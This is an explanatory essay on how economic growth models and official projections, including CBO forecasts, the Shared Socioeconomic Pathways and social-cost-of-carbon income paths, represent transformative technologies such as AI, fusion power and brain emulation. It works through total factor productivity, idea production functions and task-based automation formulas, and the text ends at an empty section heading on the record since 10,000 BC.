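# How economic growth models treat transformative technological change beyond labour automation

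## How growth models represent technology

Economic growth models are equations that relate a country's output to its workers, capital (buildings, machines, software) and technology, and trace how these change over time. Economists use them to explain past growth and to project incomes, population and emissions decades ahead. The main fact they have to explain is that income per person in the United States has grown steadily for 150 years, at around 2 percent a year. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) starts from this figure.

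Transformative technological change is harder to model than steady growth. It means new technology that alters the growth rate, the goods people consume, or the conditions of life across a whole society, as the steam engine and electricity did. Most recent work concerns advanced AI and treats it as labour automation, in which a machine takes over a task that a person used to do. But electricity also lit houses, and the steam engine carried people across continents. Whether the standard equations can represent these effects depends on what their symbols stand for.

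### Output and the residual

A production function is a formula that gives an economy's output from its capital, labour and level of technology. The commonest one, the Cobb-Douglas function, is

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K capital, L labour and a a number between 0 and 1. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. In a competitive economy a is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, historically about a third according to Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the theory. The remaining symbol, A, is total factor productivity (TFP): output per unit of combined capital and labour. It is the usual stand-in for technology. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, starts from the same three ingredients, and puts AI that could perform every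 human task outside its scope.

Nobody observes A. Economists work it out by growth accounting, which Robert Solow put on a theoretical footing in 1957. For small changes,

growth of Y = growth of A + a × growth of K + (1−a) × growth of L

and everything except the growth of A is measurable. Take American private business outside farming in 2025. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output grew 2.6 percent, capital 2.7 percent and labour 1.1 percent. The Bureau's figures imply a weight on capital of about 0.375, so capital contributed roughly 1.0 percentage point and labour 0.7. That leaves 0.9, which the Bureau, working from unrounded data, publishes as 0.8. This remainder, the residual, is what most growth models mean by a year's technological progress.

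Total factor productivity (TFP) is an imperfect measure of technology. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes it as the joint effect of technical change, efficiency, economies of scale, the movement of resources between uses, and other factors. *Solow and Growth Accounting* (Crafts, 2008) shows that it also depends heavily on how economists account for inputs. Solow credited technical change with seven-eighths of the growth in American output per worker between 1909 and 1949. Edward Denison, looking at more recent growth, counted workers' education separately and got the residual down to a little under half. Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches then measured capital more carefully and cut estimated TFP growth for 1945–65 from 1.6 percent a year to 0.1 percent. The residual shrank because economists had reassigned part of technology's contribution to other inputs, not because technology had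 become less important. The Bureau still does this by counting software and research spending as capital. Such intellectual property supplied 1.6 of the 2.7 percentage points of growth in capital input in 2024.

Jones roughly splits the 2 percent for the period since 1950 into 0.5 percentage points from rising education, 0.2 from a larger share of people in work, and 1.3 from TFP (in units that make it somewhat larger than the Bureau's measure). He attributes about 1.0 of the TFP contribution to new ideas and the other 0.3 to better matching of people to jobs, mostly as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined. He acknowledges that the 0.3 is tentative.

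Growth accounting also gives a young technology very little weight. It weights each industry's productivity growth by the ratio of the industry's sales to GDP. Crafts cites a weight of 1.4 percent for the production of information technology in the United States between 1973 and 1995, so productivity growth of 20 percent a year in that industry would add less than 0.3 percentage points to national productivity growth. A therefore barely rises at first even when the new technology is a general-purpose one, meaning that it spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it.

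### Where A comes from

In Solow's original model A simply rises. Greenwood and Jovanovic, in *Accounting for Growth*, compare it to manna from heaven: it costs nothing and improves every machine and worker alike, old or new. That will do for drawing a trend, but it is no help in asking what happens when a technology changes the pace of invention. For that, economists add an idea production function, a formula that gives the rate of new discoveries from research effort and the stock of existing knowledge:

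dA/dt = d L^m A^p

The left side is the speed at which A rises. On the right, L now means only research effort, roughly the number of researchers, and the constant d is their general productivity. The exponent m allows for duplication. If m is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of discoveries, because some of them work on the same discoveries. The exponent p captures how past discoveries affect the next one. They help if p is positive, but if p is negative, the easy discoveries have already been made and each new one takes more work.

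Total research effort matters here, not effort per head, because ideas are "nonrival". Once someone has written a spreadsheet program, a million people can use it, but each of them needs their own computer.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, g = d L^m A^(p−1). With p below 1, the last factor shrinks as A grows, so g stays constant only if research effort grows just fast enough to make up for it. That requires m n + (p−1) g = 0, where n is the growth rate of research effort, and so

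g = m n / (1−p)

If m = 1, p = −2 and the number of researchers grows 3 percent a year, ideas grow 3/3 = 1 percent a year, and the number of researchers has to increase eightfold every time A doubles. Jones reports that p of about −2 fits the aggregate American data if m is 1, but p varies widely between technologies. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, came to require 18 times the research effort of the early 1970s, which corresponds to p of about 0.8. For corn and soybeans, p is closer to −5 or −6.

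Under the formula, a one-time jump in the number of researchers raises idea growth temporarily and the level of A permanently. If the number of researchers doubled overnight and then kept growing at 3 percent a year, idea growth would jump from 1 to 2 percent. Jones calculates that half of the extra growth would be gone in about 14 years. Growth would eventually return to 1 percent, with A about 26 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

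### Production as a set of tasks

Automation moves particular tasks from people to machines, as a welding robot does, so it fits awkwardly into models where technology makes workers or machines in general more productive. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) therefore models production as a set of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving, dyeing, keeping the accounts and selling the result. The model orders tasks from least to most suited to people relative to machines. Machines do the tasks up to some point in this order, and people do the rest. Automation moves that point further along, while new tasks for people, such as computerised design, extend the far end.

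In the simplest version, which Jones takes from Joseph Zeira, multiplying the tasks together gives back Y = A K^a L^(1−a), where a is now the share of tasks that machines perform. Automation raises a without changing A. Long-run growth in output per worker is the growth rate of A divided by (1−a), because higher output pays for more machines, which raise output again. If A grows 1 percent a year, automating enough tasks to raise a from a third to a half lifts growth from 1.5 to 2 percent.

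Jones points out that evidence from the twentieth century refutes this version. Machines kept taking over tasks, yet capital's share of income and the growth rate both stayed roughly constant. One explanation, from Acemoglu and Restrepo, is that new tasks for people appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones. Another is that tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, and buyers respond by using e percent more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is e. For left and right shoes it is zero, and in the Cobb-Douglas function it is exactly 1. Suppose two equally important tasks are each done at a level of 1, and total output is 1. If one task improves a thousandfold, output rises to about 32 with an elasticity of 1, but to just under 2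 with an elasticity of 0.5. In the second case, no further improvement in that task could take output past 2, because the other task has become a weak link, meaning one that limits output however much the others improve.

Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that the cost savings from automation also appear in measured TFP. Measured TFP alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a rise in A that comes from a robot displacing a welder from one that comes from a better alloy.

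### Routes other than replacing workers

*AI and the Economy* (2026) lists five channels through which AI can affect productivity, including automation, the augmentation of skilled workers such as physicians and engineers, and innovation. A fuller list would also include the effects of technology on society that do not depend on changes in productivity.

The most familiar route is to improve existing machines that people still operate. If the improvement helps capital and labour equally, it is a rise in A, and a model with a single A handles it well. If it helps only the machines, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in a rewritten version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put that elasticity at no more than 1 today. If it is below 1, labour limits output even when machines improve endlessly, which is the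 same ceiling as for the improved task above. A Cobb-Douglas model with one A has no such ceiling, so it will overstate the effect of improving machines alone.

A technology can also speed up invention, as microscopes and DNA sequencers have. A model with a single A that rises on a fixed trend can be adjusted afterwards to match the result, but it cannot generate it. A model with an idea production function can, and in such a model, which parameter the technology changes matters more than the size of the change. A tool that doubles d, the productivity of every researcher, has the same temporary effect on growth as doubling the number of researchers when m is 1. A tool that raised p from −2 to −1 would permanently lift long-run growth from 1 to 1.5 percent. The two tools could have similar effects on growth at first.

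New goods, meaning products or services that nobody could buy at any price before their invention, are harder to represent in these formulas. Y is real GDP, and Trammell explains that its growth is the average growth of each good's quantity, weighted by spending. A new good has no past quantity, so it has no growth rate when it arrives. Since economists calculate A from Y, whatever Y leaves out is also missing from A.

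Technologies that change lifespans or population size act on L in two places, because people are both workers and researchers. Jones argues that the share of the population doing research cannot rise forever, so n must eventually settle at the population growth rate. If the population shrinks, the stock of ideas in his model approaches a fixed limit and living standards stagnate. Y does not include the value of an extra decade of life to the person who lives it.

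Finally, a technology can change the risk of catastrophe, which the production function has no term for. Suppose a weapon raises the yearly chance of civilisational collapse from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The chance of getting through a century falls from about 90 to 82 percent, but output in every year before a collapse is unchanged. Trammell and Korinek make the related point that the Manhattan Project's budget is a poor guide to the importance of the atomic bomb.

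### Some hard cases

Electric light was a better machine in the factory and, arguably, a new good at home, where it replaced a flame. Estimates of A based on conventional output data can miss much of this improvement. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) compared the true price of light with a conventional price index and found that the index understated the growth of light output since 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* attributes most of the fall in price between 1300 and 2000 to a nearly 1,400-fold gain in efficiency, and only a factor of ten to cheaper fuel and electricity. Light is only one good, and it would be rash to apply Nordhaus's factor to the whole economy, but its output can be measured in constant physical units, unlike that of most goods.

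A vaccine works mainly by lengthening lives and increasing the population. If it prevents sick days, L rises because people work more hours. If it saves lives, L also rises, but output per worker can fall until investment catches up. With the capital exponent a at one third, 1 percent more workers using the same capital produce only about 0.67 percent more, so output per worker falls by about a third of a percent. Output per worker can therefore be a poor measure of what people care about.

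The routes have opposite effects in the case of the contraceptive pill. American regulators approved it in 1960, but most young unmarried women could not easily get it until states changed their laws on minors in the late 1960s and early 1970s. In *The Power of the Pill*, Goldin and Katz (2002) used differences in timing between states and birth cohorts to argue that the pill made long professional training easier for women to pursue and delayed marriage. Women were 10 percent of first-year law students in 1970 and 36 percent in 1980. The whole rise cannot be attributed to the pill, because feminism and antidiscrimination law were changing too, and Goldin and Katz consider both as rival explanations.

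In a growth model, more women in professions means more labour and a better use of talent, and the better use of talent appears in A. It could also mean more invention. Women were still under 12 percent of American inventors in 2016, and Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over the next century. But if the pill lowers births, it also lowers n and therefore long-run growth. A forecaster who treats A as a measure of engineering progress would miss both effects.

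Cheap fusion power seems a clear example of a technology that raises A, though the gain might be smaller than its reputation suggests. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in output below 5 percent. If fusion had the same effect as a tenfold increase in those resources, a Cobb-Douglas function with a resource exponent of 0.05 would give a one-time rise in output of 12 percent, before any extra investment. This estimate is crude because the cost of energy includes power stations as well as fuel, and the 5 percent reflects how people use resources at present prices. Uses that would be worthwhile only with nearly free power are new goods, which today's spending shares don't reflect. The formula also leaves out any reduction in the risk of climate catastrophe from displacing fossil fuels.

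Brain emulation, meaning software that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain, would affect growth by nearly every route at once. It is a form of labour automation. In a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, which Trammell and Korinek work through, machines able to do all human work become cheap enough to use, and growth rises from 4.3 to 45 percent a year. They note that these machines can be read as emulations that were always feasible but at first too expensive. Emulated scientists would also speed up invention. If emulations count as people, the technology also causes a population boom, which makes it unclear what "output per person" should mean. In Trammell and Korinek's simplified version of Hanson's model, average income soars if only biological humans are counted, but falls if emulations are included, because the number of machine workers eventually grows faster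 than output.

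## What published projections assume about future technology

Governments and climate researchers have to put a number on future technology even if they have no theory of it. Whether the United States can carry its debt in 2056 depends on output that year, and the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide depends partly on how rich people are when the harm occurs. The projections they use mostly represent technology as a growth rate and seldom include separate terms for faster invention, new goods or catastrophe.

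### The Congressional Budget Office

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares baseline economic and budget projections for the US Congress, which forecast what will happen if present policies and trends continue. Congress uses them as a benchmark for policy. In the summary of its February outlook, CBO (2026) expects wider use of generative AI to help speed up productivity growth, counteracting the slow growth of an ageing labour force. In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), CBO projects that potential GDP, the most output the economy can sustain, will grow by 2.1 percent a year up to 2030 and 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036.

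*CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz 2025) describes the agency's method as of July 2025. CBO estimates the potential labour force, capital services and potential TFP in the nonfarm business sector, and combines them in a Solow-type growth model. It projects long-run TFP growth from a weighted average of the past 25 years, then adds the effects of any policy or economic change that departs significantly from that period. Some of these additions concern invention. When CBO expected a surge of immigration, for example, it allowed for more scientists and engineers, whose effect on innovation builds up slowly over ten years. It also counts knowledge spillovers from the additional private research that a tax break encourages.

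CBO also raises its projection of annual TFP growth in nonfarm business by 0.1 percentage points over the coming decade to account for AI, according to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*. That sector is about three-quarters of the economy, so the direct effect on GDP growth is about 0.075 points a year, and the extra output then finances extra capital. Dynan and her co-authors estimate that a boost five times as large would leave GDP 5 percent higher after ten years. A fifth of that is 1 percent, which matches the figure from the outlook reported by Bove (2026) in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, that output in 2036 is 1 percent higher than it would have been without AI. This is not negligible by the standards of budget forecasting. For comparison, according to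 Betz, $500 billion of extra federal spending on infrastructure, paid for by cutting other spending, would raise GDP by 0.12 percent in 2034.

CBO projects that TFP in nonfarm business will grow by an average of 1.1 percent a year over the thirty years to 2056, but it has not published how much of this, if any, it attributes to AI after the first decade. If AI's contribution of 0.1 percentage points a year lasted all thirty years, scaling down the estimates of Dynan and colleagues suggests that GDP in 2056 would be about 3 percent higher than without AI.

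Small changes in assumed TFP growth have a large effect on projected debt. CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. Dynan and her co-authors calculate that another 0.5 points a year of TFP growth would lower the 2056 figure by 39 percentage points, about half of the projected rise. Their most extreme scenario adds 1 point a year and assumes 6 percent fewer workers, with all the extra income going to owners of capital. This is still far from explosive growth, in which world output grows by roughly 30 percent a year or more, about ten times recent rates. Dynan and her co-authors also leave out AI's effects on the environment, social interactions and national security, so in every scenario AI affects the budget only through productivity, jobs and the distribution of income.

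Because it uses a 25-year average, the baseline responds slowly to a break in the trend. If TFP growth rose by one percentage point this year and stayed there, a simple 25-year average would be only 0.04 points higher after one year and 0.2 points higher after five. CBO weights the years, so its average would move somewhat differently, but any average that long will lag. Until the average catches up, the projection includes the effect of a transformative technology only if forecasters add it by hand, using their judgement about its size.

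CBO is about to revise that judgement. In October 2026 its director, Phillip Swagel, told a conference that the agency had detected a rise in TFP, and that its next forecasts, due in early 2027, would incorporate its views on AI and show stronger growth (Ma 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). But the rise in TFP is weak evidence that AI is raising productivity. Economists at the Federal Reserve have found only small effects of AI on national productivity so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

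### The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

Climate researchers need projections for every country to 2100. Most use the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about how the world might develop, with figures for population, education and income. The storylines are a sustainable world (SSP1), a middle course (SSP2), regional rivalry (SSP3), deep inequality (SSP4) and rapid growth powered by fossil fuels (SSP5). They have no assigned probabilities, and they describe technological change as fast, medium or slow without specifying which technologies arrive.

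The most widely used income figures come from a growth model at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Dellink and colleagues (2017), in *Long-term Economic Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, describe a production function with capital, labour, education and energy, in which the leading countries define a productivity frontier. The frontier moves out smoothly, at a pace that depends on the storyline, and other countries converge on it. Stripped of the details, the rule for a country's technology is

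growth of A = growth of the frontier + s × (log of the frontier's A − log of the country's A)

where s is the speed of convergence. Take a country whose A is a quarter of the frontier's, and let s be 2 percent a year. The log gap is 1.39, so the country's A at first grows 2.8 points a year faster than the frontier. After 35 years it has reached half the frontier's level, and after 50 years about 60 percent. Most of the growth in a poor country therefore comes from adopting what already exists elsewhere. New technology enters through the first term, which the modellers choose.

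In the original version of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), world income per person starts at roughly $10,000 in 2010, in 2005 dollars. By 2100 it reaches about $22,000 in SSP3 and about $140,000 in SSP5, which means average growth of about 0.9 and 3 percent a year. SSP5, the most technologically dynamic of the five pathways, therefore grows somewhat faster than the American average since the nineteenth century, and much of that growth is poor countries catching up. Studies that use the pathways can still include a new energy source, because climate modellers represent power stations and fuels separately. But these studies usually take the baseline incomes as given, so cheap fusion would lower emissions in them without speeding up innovation.

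A 2024 update gave the pathways new population and income figures, starting from more recent data that included the effects of the pandemic. It kept the storylines and the convergence approach, so it corrected the starting point more than the treatment of technology.

*Chasing Artificial Intelligence in Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Carlsen et al., 2024) argues that the pathways omit AI, which has probably reached a turning point and could influence long-term development in ways that matter for the climate. The storylines date from the early 2010s, before current AI systems. By contrast, *The IPCC Shared Socio-Economic Pathways* (Welch, 2024) criticises the pathways for breaking with historical trends and proposes replacements that stay closer to them.

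Both could be right, because Welch objects to the pathways' numbers and Carlsen to the causes behind them. A pathway can depart from the trend because poor countries converge faster than they ever have, yet still include no important new technology. Welch and Carlsen disagree about the remedy. Returning to the trend would make the pathways better forecasts if the coming decades resemble past ones, but less useful for Carlsen's purpose, which is to show how the climate problem changes if the coming decades are different. The pathways come without probabilities, so they were arguably built for Carlsen's purpose. But researchers routinely treat SSP2 as the expected course of events, and Welch's test is fair for that use.

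### The Resources for the Future projections

Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, set out to supply the missing probabilities. Its projections are inputs to the social cost of carbon, the dollar damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Some of that damage will occur centuries from now, so the projections extend to 2300. The US Environmental Protection Agency used them in 2023 for its central estimate of $190 a tonne.

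Rennert, Prest, Pizer and colleagues (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, built the income projections from a statistical model and a survey of experts. The model, by Müller, Stock and Watson, extrapolates from more than a century of national growth records to produce thousands of possible paths. The survey asked ten economists for a range of outcomes, with probabilities, for income per person in the advanced economies in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Rennert and colleagues then weighted the model's paths to match the economists' combined view.

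An unprecedented technology could enter the projections only at the second step. The paths already reflect whatever steam, electricity and computers did to growth, but the historical record contains nothing about technologies to come. An economist who expected AI or fusion power to speed up growth could give more probability to high incomes. However, reweighting only changes the probabilities of paths that the statistical model has already generated, so it cannot introduce a sudden acceleration if none of those paths has one.

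Rennert and colleagues also limit extreme growth paths. Average growth over the full period to 2300 has to lie between −0.88 and +5.1 percent a year, bounds they took from the survey. They loosened the bounds over shorter periods to allow for the most extreme growth in the historical record, since a country can boom or collapse for a decade at rates nobody expects to last for centuries.

The case for a cap rests on compounding. Growth of 5 percent a year from 2020 to 2300 multiplies income by

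1.05^280 ≈ 860,000

so a person on $20,000 a year would have a descendant on about $17 billion. It is hard to say what such an income would mean, let alone what a degree of warming would cost someone who had it. The statistical model was also built to forecast about a century ahead. When a model runs nearly three times as long, a small error in the tail of its distribution can grow into an enormous one, and a few paths of this kind can dominate any average across the whole collection.

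These are good reasons to distrust the tail, but the cap is an odd remedy for the example, because an upper bound of 5.1 percent still allows income to grow about 1.1 million-fold over 280 years. At the lower bound of −0.88 percent, income would fall to about 8 percent of its present level over the same period. The long-run bounds include nearly every serious forecast of average growth.

The bounds on average growth over the whole period even leave room for a period of explosive growth. If income per person grew 30 percent a year for 34 years and 2 percent a year for the rest, the average would be just under 5.1 percent. The bounds for shorter periods are looser, but they would rule out such a path sooner because they are based on history, and no large economy has ever grown at close to 30 percent a year for even a decade. The cap therefore excludes some very long runs of fast growth because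 economists find them implausible, and short bursts because they have no precedent. The second reason assumes that future technology won't raise growth far above past rates, which is the point in question for a technology that might have no precedent.

The cap also excludes a lasting collapse to below 8 percent of present income. Human extinction is outside the projections altogether.

Paths of very fast growth contribute little to the social cost of carbon, as long as damage stays roughly proportional to income, because the Environmental Protection Agency discounts future damage more heavily when consumption grows faster. Its central discount rate is 0.2 percent plus 1.24 times the growth rate of consumption. Suppose warming costs people 1 percent of their income two centuries from now. If income grows 1 percent a year, the discount rate is 1.44 percent. If income grows 5 percent a year,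 the loss is far larger in dollars, but the discount rate is 6.4 percent. Measured today, the loss on the slow path is about six times as large as the loss on the fast one. Cutting off the highest growth paths should therefore not change the estimate much, and the lower bound probably matters more. The highest paths matter most, however, when the projections are used to estimate average income in 2200.

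### Task shares and cost savings

The best-known short forecasts of AI's effect on productivity come from a formula with two main terms:

rise in TFP = share of tasks affected × average cost saving in those tasks

This method applies Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small improvement in one activity raises national TFP by the size of the improvement times the activity's sales as a share of GDP. The same weighting kept the contribution of information technology small before 1995. The theorem is convenient because a forecaster does not need to know how the improvement spreads through the economy, since the sales share already captures that.

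Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, made a ten-year forecast of AI's economic effects. He took the share of tasks that AI could affect from a study of language models by Eloundou and colleagues, and the fraction of those worth handing to AI within ten years from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. He averaged the labour-cost savings from two studies of AI tools, one of writing tasks and the other of customer-service agents. He then multiplied this average by labour's share of task costs, since labour is only part of the cost of a task.

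Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence. Their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. The right-hand column below gives a set of inputs that reproduces the median.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% |
| Fraction of those worth handing over within ten years | 23% | 50% |
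| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| Rise in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu's figures give 4.6 percent of tasks (0.199 × 0.23) and a cost saving of 14.4 percent (0.27 × 0.535). Multiplying the two gives 0.66 percent over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year, slightly less than CBO's addition. He considers this an upper estimate because the evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks brings the total below 0.53 percent.

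The two results differ by a factor of ten, although no single input differs by a factor of more than about three. The share of tasks contributes a factor of 3, the fraction of those tasks worth automating 2.2, the labour saving 1.5, and labour's share almost nothing. The fraction worth automating is probably the least secure input. Svanberg's team studied image-recognition systems, which often need costly adaptation to each workplace, and Acemoglu applied the result to AI in general. The fraction should rise if computing gets cheaper and a single system can do many jobs with little adaptation. But the formula cannot predict when, because all four inputs come from outside it.

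A more basic limit is that Hulten's theorem holds exactly only for small changes, because large changes alter the shares. In the earlier example, two tasks are equally important and one improves a thousandfold. Fixed shares of one half imply a 32-fold rise in output, which is correct only if the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. Output only doubles if the elasticity is 0.5, and rises about 270-fold if it is 2. This matters little for a saving of 14 percent on a twentieth of all tasks, but for a technology that transformed most tasks, the formula could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

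Multiplying cost savings by a product's share of sales misses the gains from new products, because a product that does not exist yet has no sales. Acemoglu acknowledges that new tasks and products could bring larger benefits, for instance if AI gave nurses, teachers and electricians reliable information for their work, but he thinks the AI industry would have to change direction for this to happen widely. He also warns that some new products, such as tools for manipulating people online, could raise GDP while making people worse off.

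He also leaves out scientific breakthroughs. He mentions protein folding and the discovery of new crystal structures as signs that AI could change how science works, but judges large advances of this kind unlikely within the ten years he covers. His small final estimate depends on this forecast about timing, which he made in 2024.

The United States spends about 3.5 percent of its GDP on research and development. A tool that doubled every researcher's productivity would let the country do the same research for half the cost, so the formula gives a one-time gain of 0.5 × 3.5, or 1.75 percent of GDP. In the idea production function from the previous section, with the same illustrative numbers, the same doubling eventually raises A by 26 percent. The comparison is loose, since much of the world's research happens outside the United States and the 26 percent takes many decades to arrive. But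 the formula counts only the savings on salaries and equipment and leaves out the additional discoveries. That omission may be tolerable over ten years, but CBO's horizon is thirty years, and the climate projections run for eighty years or more.

### The case for a neutral baseline

A defender of these projections can reply that they are not meant to anticipate transformations. CBO (2026) says in its January forecast that it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law. When Congress asks what a tax cut will cost, CBO compares two budgets that share the same assumptions about technology, so most of any error in them cancels out. For this purpose, everyone needs to use the same baseline and be able to check how CBO arrived at it.

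Budget offices also have a political reason for caution. If they could add a percentage point or two to growth for a technology whose effects nobody has measured yet, every government would cite such a technology to justify a higher forecast. AEI, a think tank in Washington, contrasts CBO's forecast of 1.8 percent growth a year through 2036 with the 3.0 percent that the administration expects. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the country can grow its way out of its debt at 3 percent, but Ma reports Swagel's rough estimate that stabilising the debt would take real growth of 5 to 6 percent. CBO can add only a small amount to its middle forecast and still accept that AI could be transformative. The House Budget Committee, which commissioned the agency's first report on AI in 2024, quotes it as comparing AI's potential to transform society with that of the steam engine and electrification.

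Errors about technology can cancel out when a projection is used to compare two policies, but they directly affect estimates of the level of debt in 2056 or the social cost of carbon. The Budget Lab at Yale, as described in Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), put productivity forecasts from a recent survey of economists and technologists into a simple budget model. In the most optimistic case, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, debt levelled off as a share of the economy, whereas in CBO's baseline it rises by 74 percentage points over thirty years.

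It is also unclear what "neutral" means for technology. A 25-year average includes the contribution of technologies that spread during that period, such as the smartphone. The right addition to that average is zero if AI only replaces them as the source of ordinary progress, but it is AI's whole effect if AI comes on top of ordinary progress. Dynan and colleagues mention the first possibility, citing Jones's finding that American growth stayed fairly stable for 150 years while one major technology followed another. CBO's 0.1 points could reflect a small effect that comes entirely on top of ordinary progress, or a larger one that mostly replaces it. The choice of 25 years is also a judgement, since a different window would include different technologies and give a different average.

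Faster growth exposes a similar ambiguity in "current law." Dynan and her co-authors estimate that faster growth lowers the debt ratio by 39 points, 30 of them because government spending does not keep up with GDP. Social Security benefits, for example, rise only with prices once a person has retired. In the Dynan projection, spending that Congress sets each year shrinks to 4.5 percent of GDP by 2056, compared with 6.1 percent in 2025, and CBO's method for alternative scenarios would lower the 2056 figure to 4.0 percent. Over long periods, Congress has kept such spending roughly in line with GDP. A faster technological trend therefore improves the budget mostly because the projection holds fixed some rules that legislators would probably change. This problem would be much worse in a real transformation, when hardly any policy could be expected to survive unchanged.

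Projecting the middle outcome also leaves out information that some users need. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that output grows 1.8 percent a year for thirty years, and a 10 percent chance that it grows 10 percent a year. In the middle outcome, output rises by a factor of 1.7, the same as if the fast case were impossible. The average is a factor of 3.3, because output rises more than seventeenfold in the fast case. A legislator planning next year's budget can reasonably use the middle outcome, but someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for rapid change needs the probability of the fast case, which neither figure gives.

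CBO publishes ranges, and gives about a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will grow by an average of 2.7 to 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. The range doesn't show how far outside it growth could be in the remaining third of cases, or what might cause that.

Simple methods should be the easiest to audit, and the task formula is very easy to audit. Anyone who rejects one of Acemoglu's inputs can replace it and quickly see how the result changes. The estimates still differ, but readers can see exactly which inputs account for the differences. The long-run baseline is harder to check. Readers can find CBO's AI adjustment for the years to 2036, when AI changes output by 1 percent, but not for the following twenty years, when the effect could be much larger.

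## Extrapolating from past growth

CBO's baseline uses a 25-year average, which means forecasting growth almost entirely from its past record. Economists have made similar forecasts from records of 118 years, 12,000 years and two million years. Their forecasts range from about 2 percent a year to infinite output by the middle of this century, and most of the difference comes from how far back the record goes.

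### The record since 1900

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, describe the kind of model that Resources for the Future used for its income paths. Their data cover income per person in 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. They split each country's income into two parts:

log of a country's income = common trend + the country's gap from the trend

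The common trend follows average income in the OECD countries. Each country's gap from that trend moves back towards a long-run average, but typically takes more than two centuries to get halfway there. Pooling countries prevents some strange results. If each country were forecast only from its own record, the middle forecast would be for South Korea to be more than six times as rich as the United States in a hundred years.

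The model ignores fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, such as recessions. That leaves only about 16 independent pieces of information about the common trend, so the forecast ranges are wide. The middle forecast is that world income per person grows 2.0 percent a year over the next century, with a two-thirds chance that the rate falls between 1.1 and 3.0 percent. Income would triple at the lower rate and grow to about 19 times its current level at the higher one.

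A transformative technology would appear in this model as a lasting change in the growth rate of the common trend. Müller and colleagues allow that rate to drift, but they had to assume a plausible range for the drift in advance, and 118 years of data barely altered that range. Halving the assumed drift narrows the forecast to between 1.5 and 2.9 percent, and raising it by half widens the forecast to between 0.7 and 3.1 percent. The width of the forecast therefore depends partly on the economists' judgement about how much long-run growth can change.

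When the model was fitted to data up to 1977, around half the countries later ended up in the bottom quarter of their predicted range relative to the trend, twice as many as there should have been. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did better.

*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared a statistical forecast of growth to 2100 with a survey of experts. The statistical method, from *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction* (Müller and Watson, 2016), fits a few slow waves to a record of past growth. The middle half of outcomes runs from 1.7 to 2.7 percent a year in the statistical forecast and from 1.4 to 2.9 percent in the survey. Over ninety years, incomes would grow to 3.5 times their starting level at the low end of the survey's range and 13 times at the high end.

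The agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the experts relied on much the same record. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that the survey included growth rates for 1900–2000 and a warm-up question about recent American growth. It included nothing on earlier centuries or advanced AI. The experts rated their expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. All of them put at least a 90 percent chance on average growth staying below 5 percent, but the survey had no question about what they expected in the remaining 10 percent of cases.

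Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested how far ahead such methods work, using six simple statistical models, three of them from Müller and Watson, on 136 economic series of about 150 years each. Each model used only the data up to a given year to produce a range that should contain the average of the next 10, 25 or 50 years 68 percent of the time. For series such as GDP growth, some of the models came reasonably close to that rate at 10 and 25 years, but none did at 50. The 50-year test is weak, because a model needs the first 48 years of data to get started, which leaves room for only two separate 50-year periods. Still, the results give no reason to trust the stated ranges over a century.

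### The record since 10,000 BC

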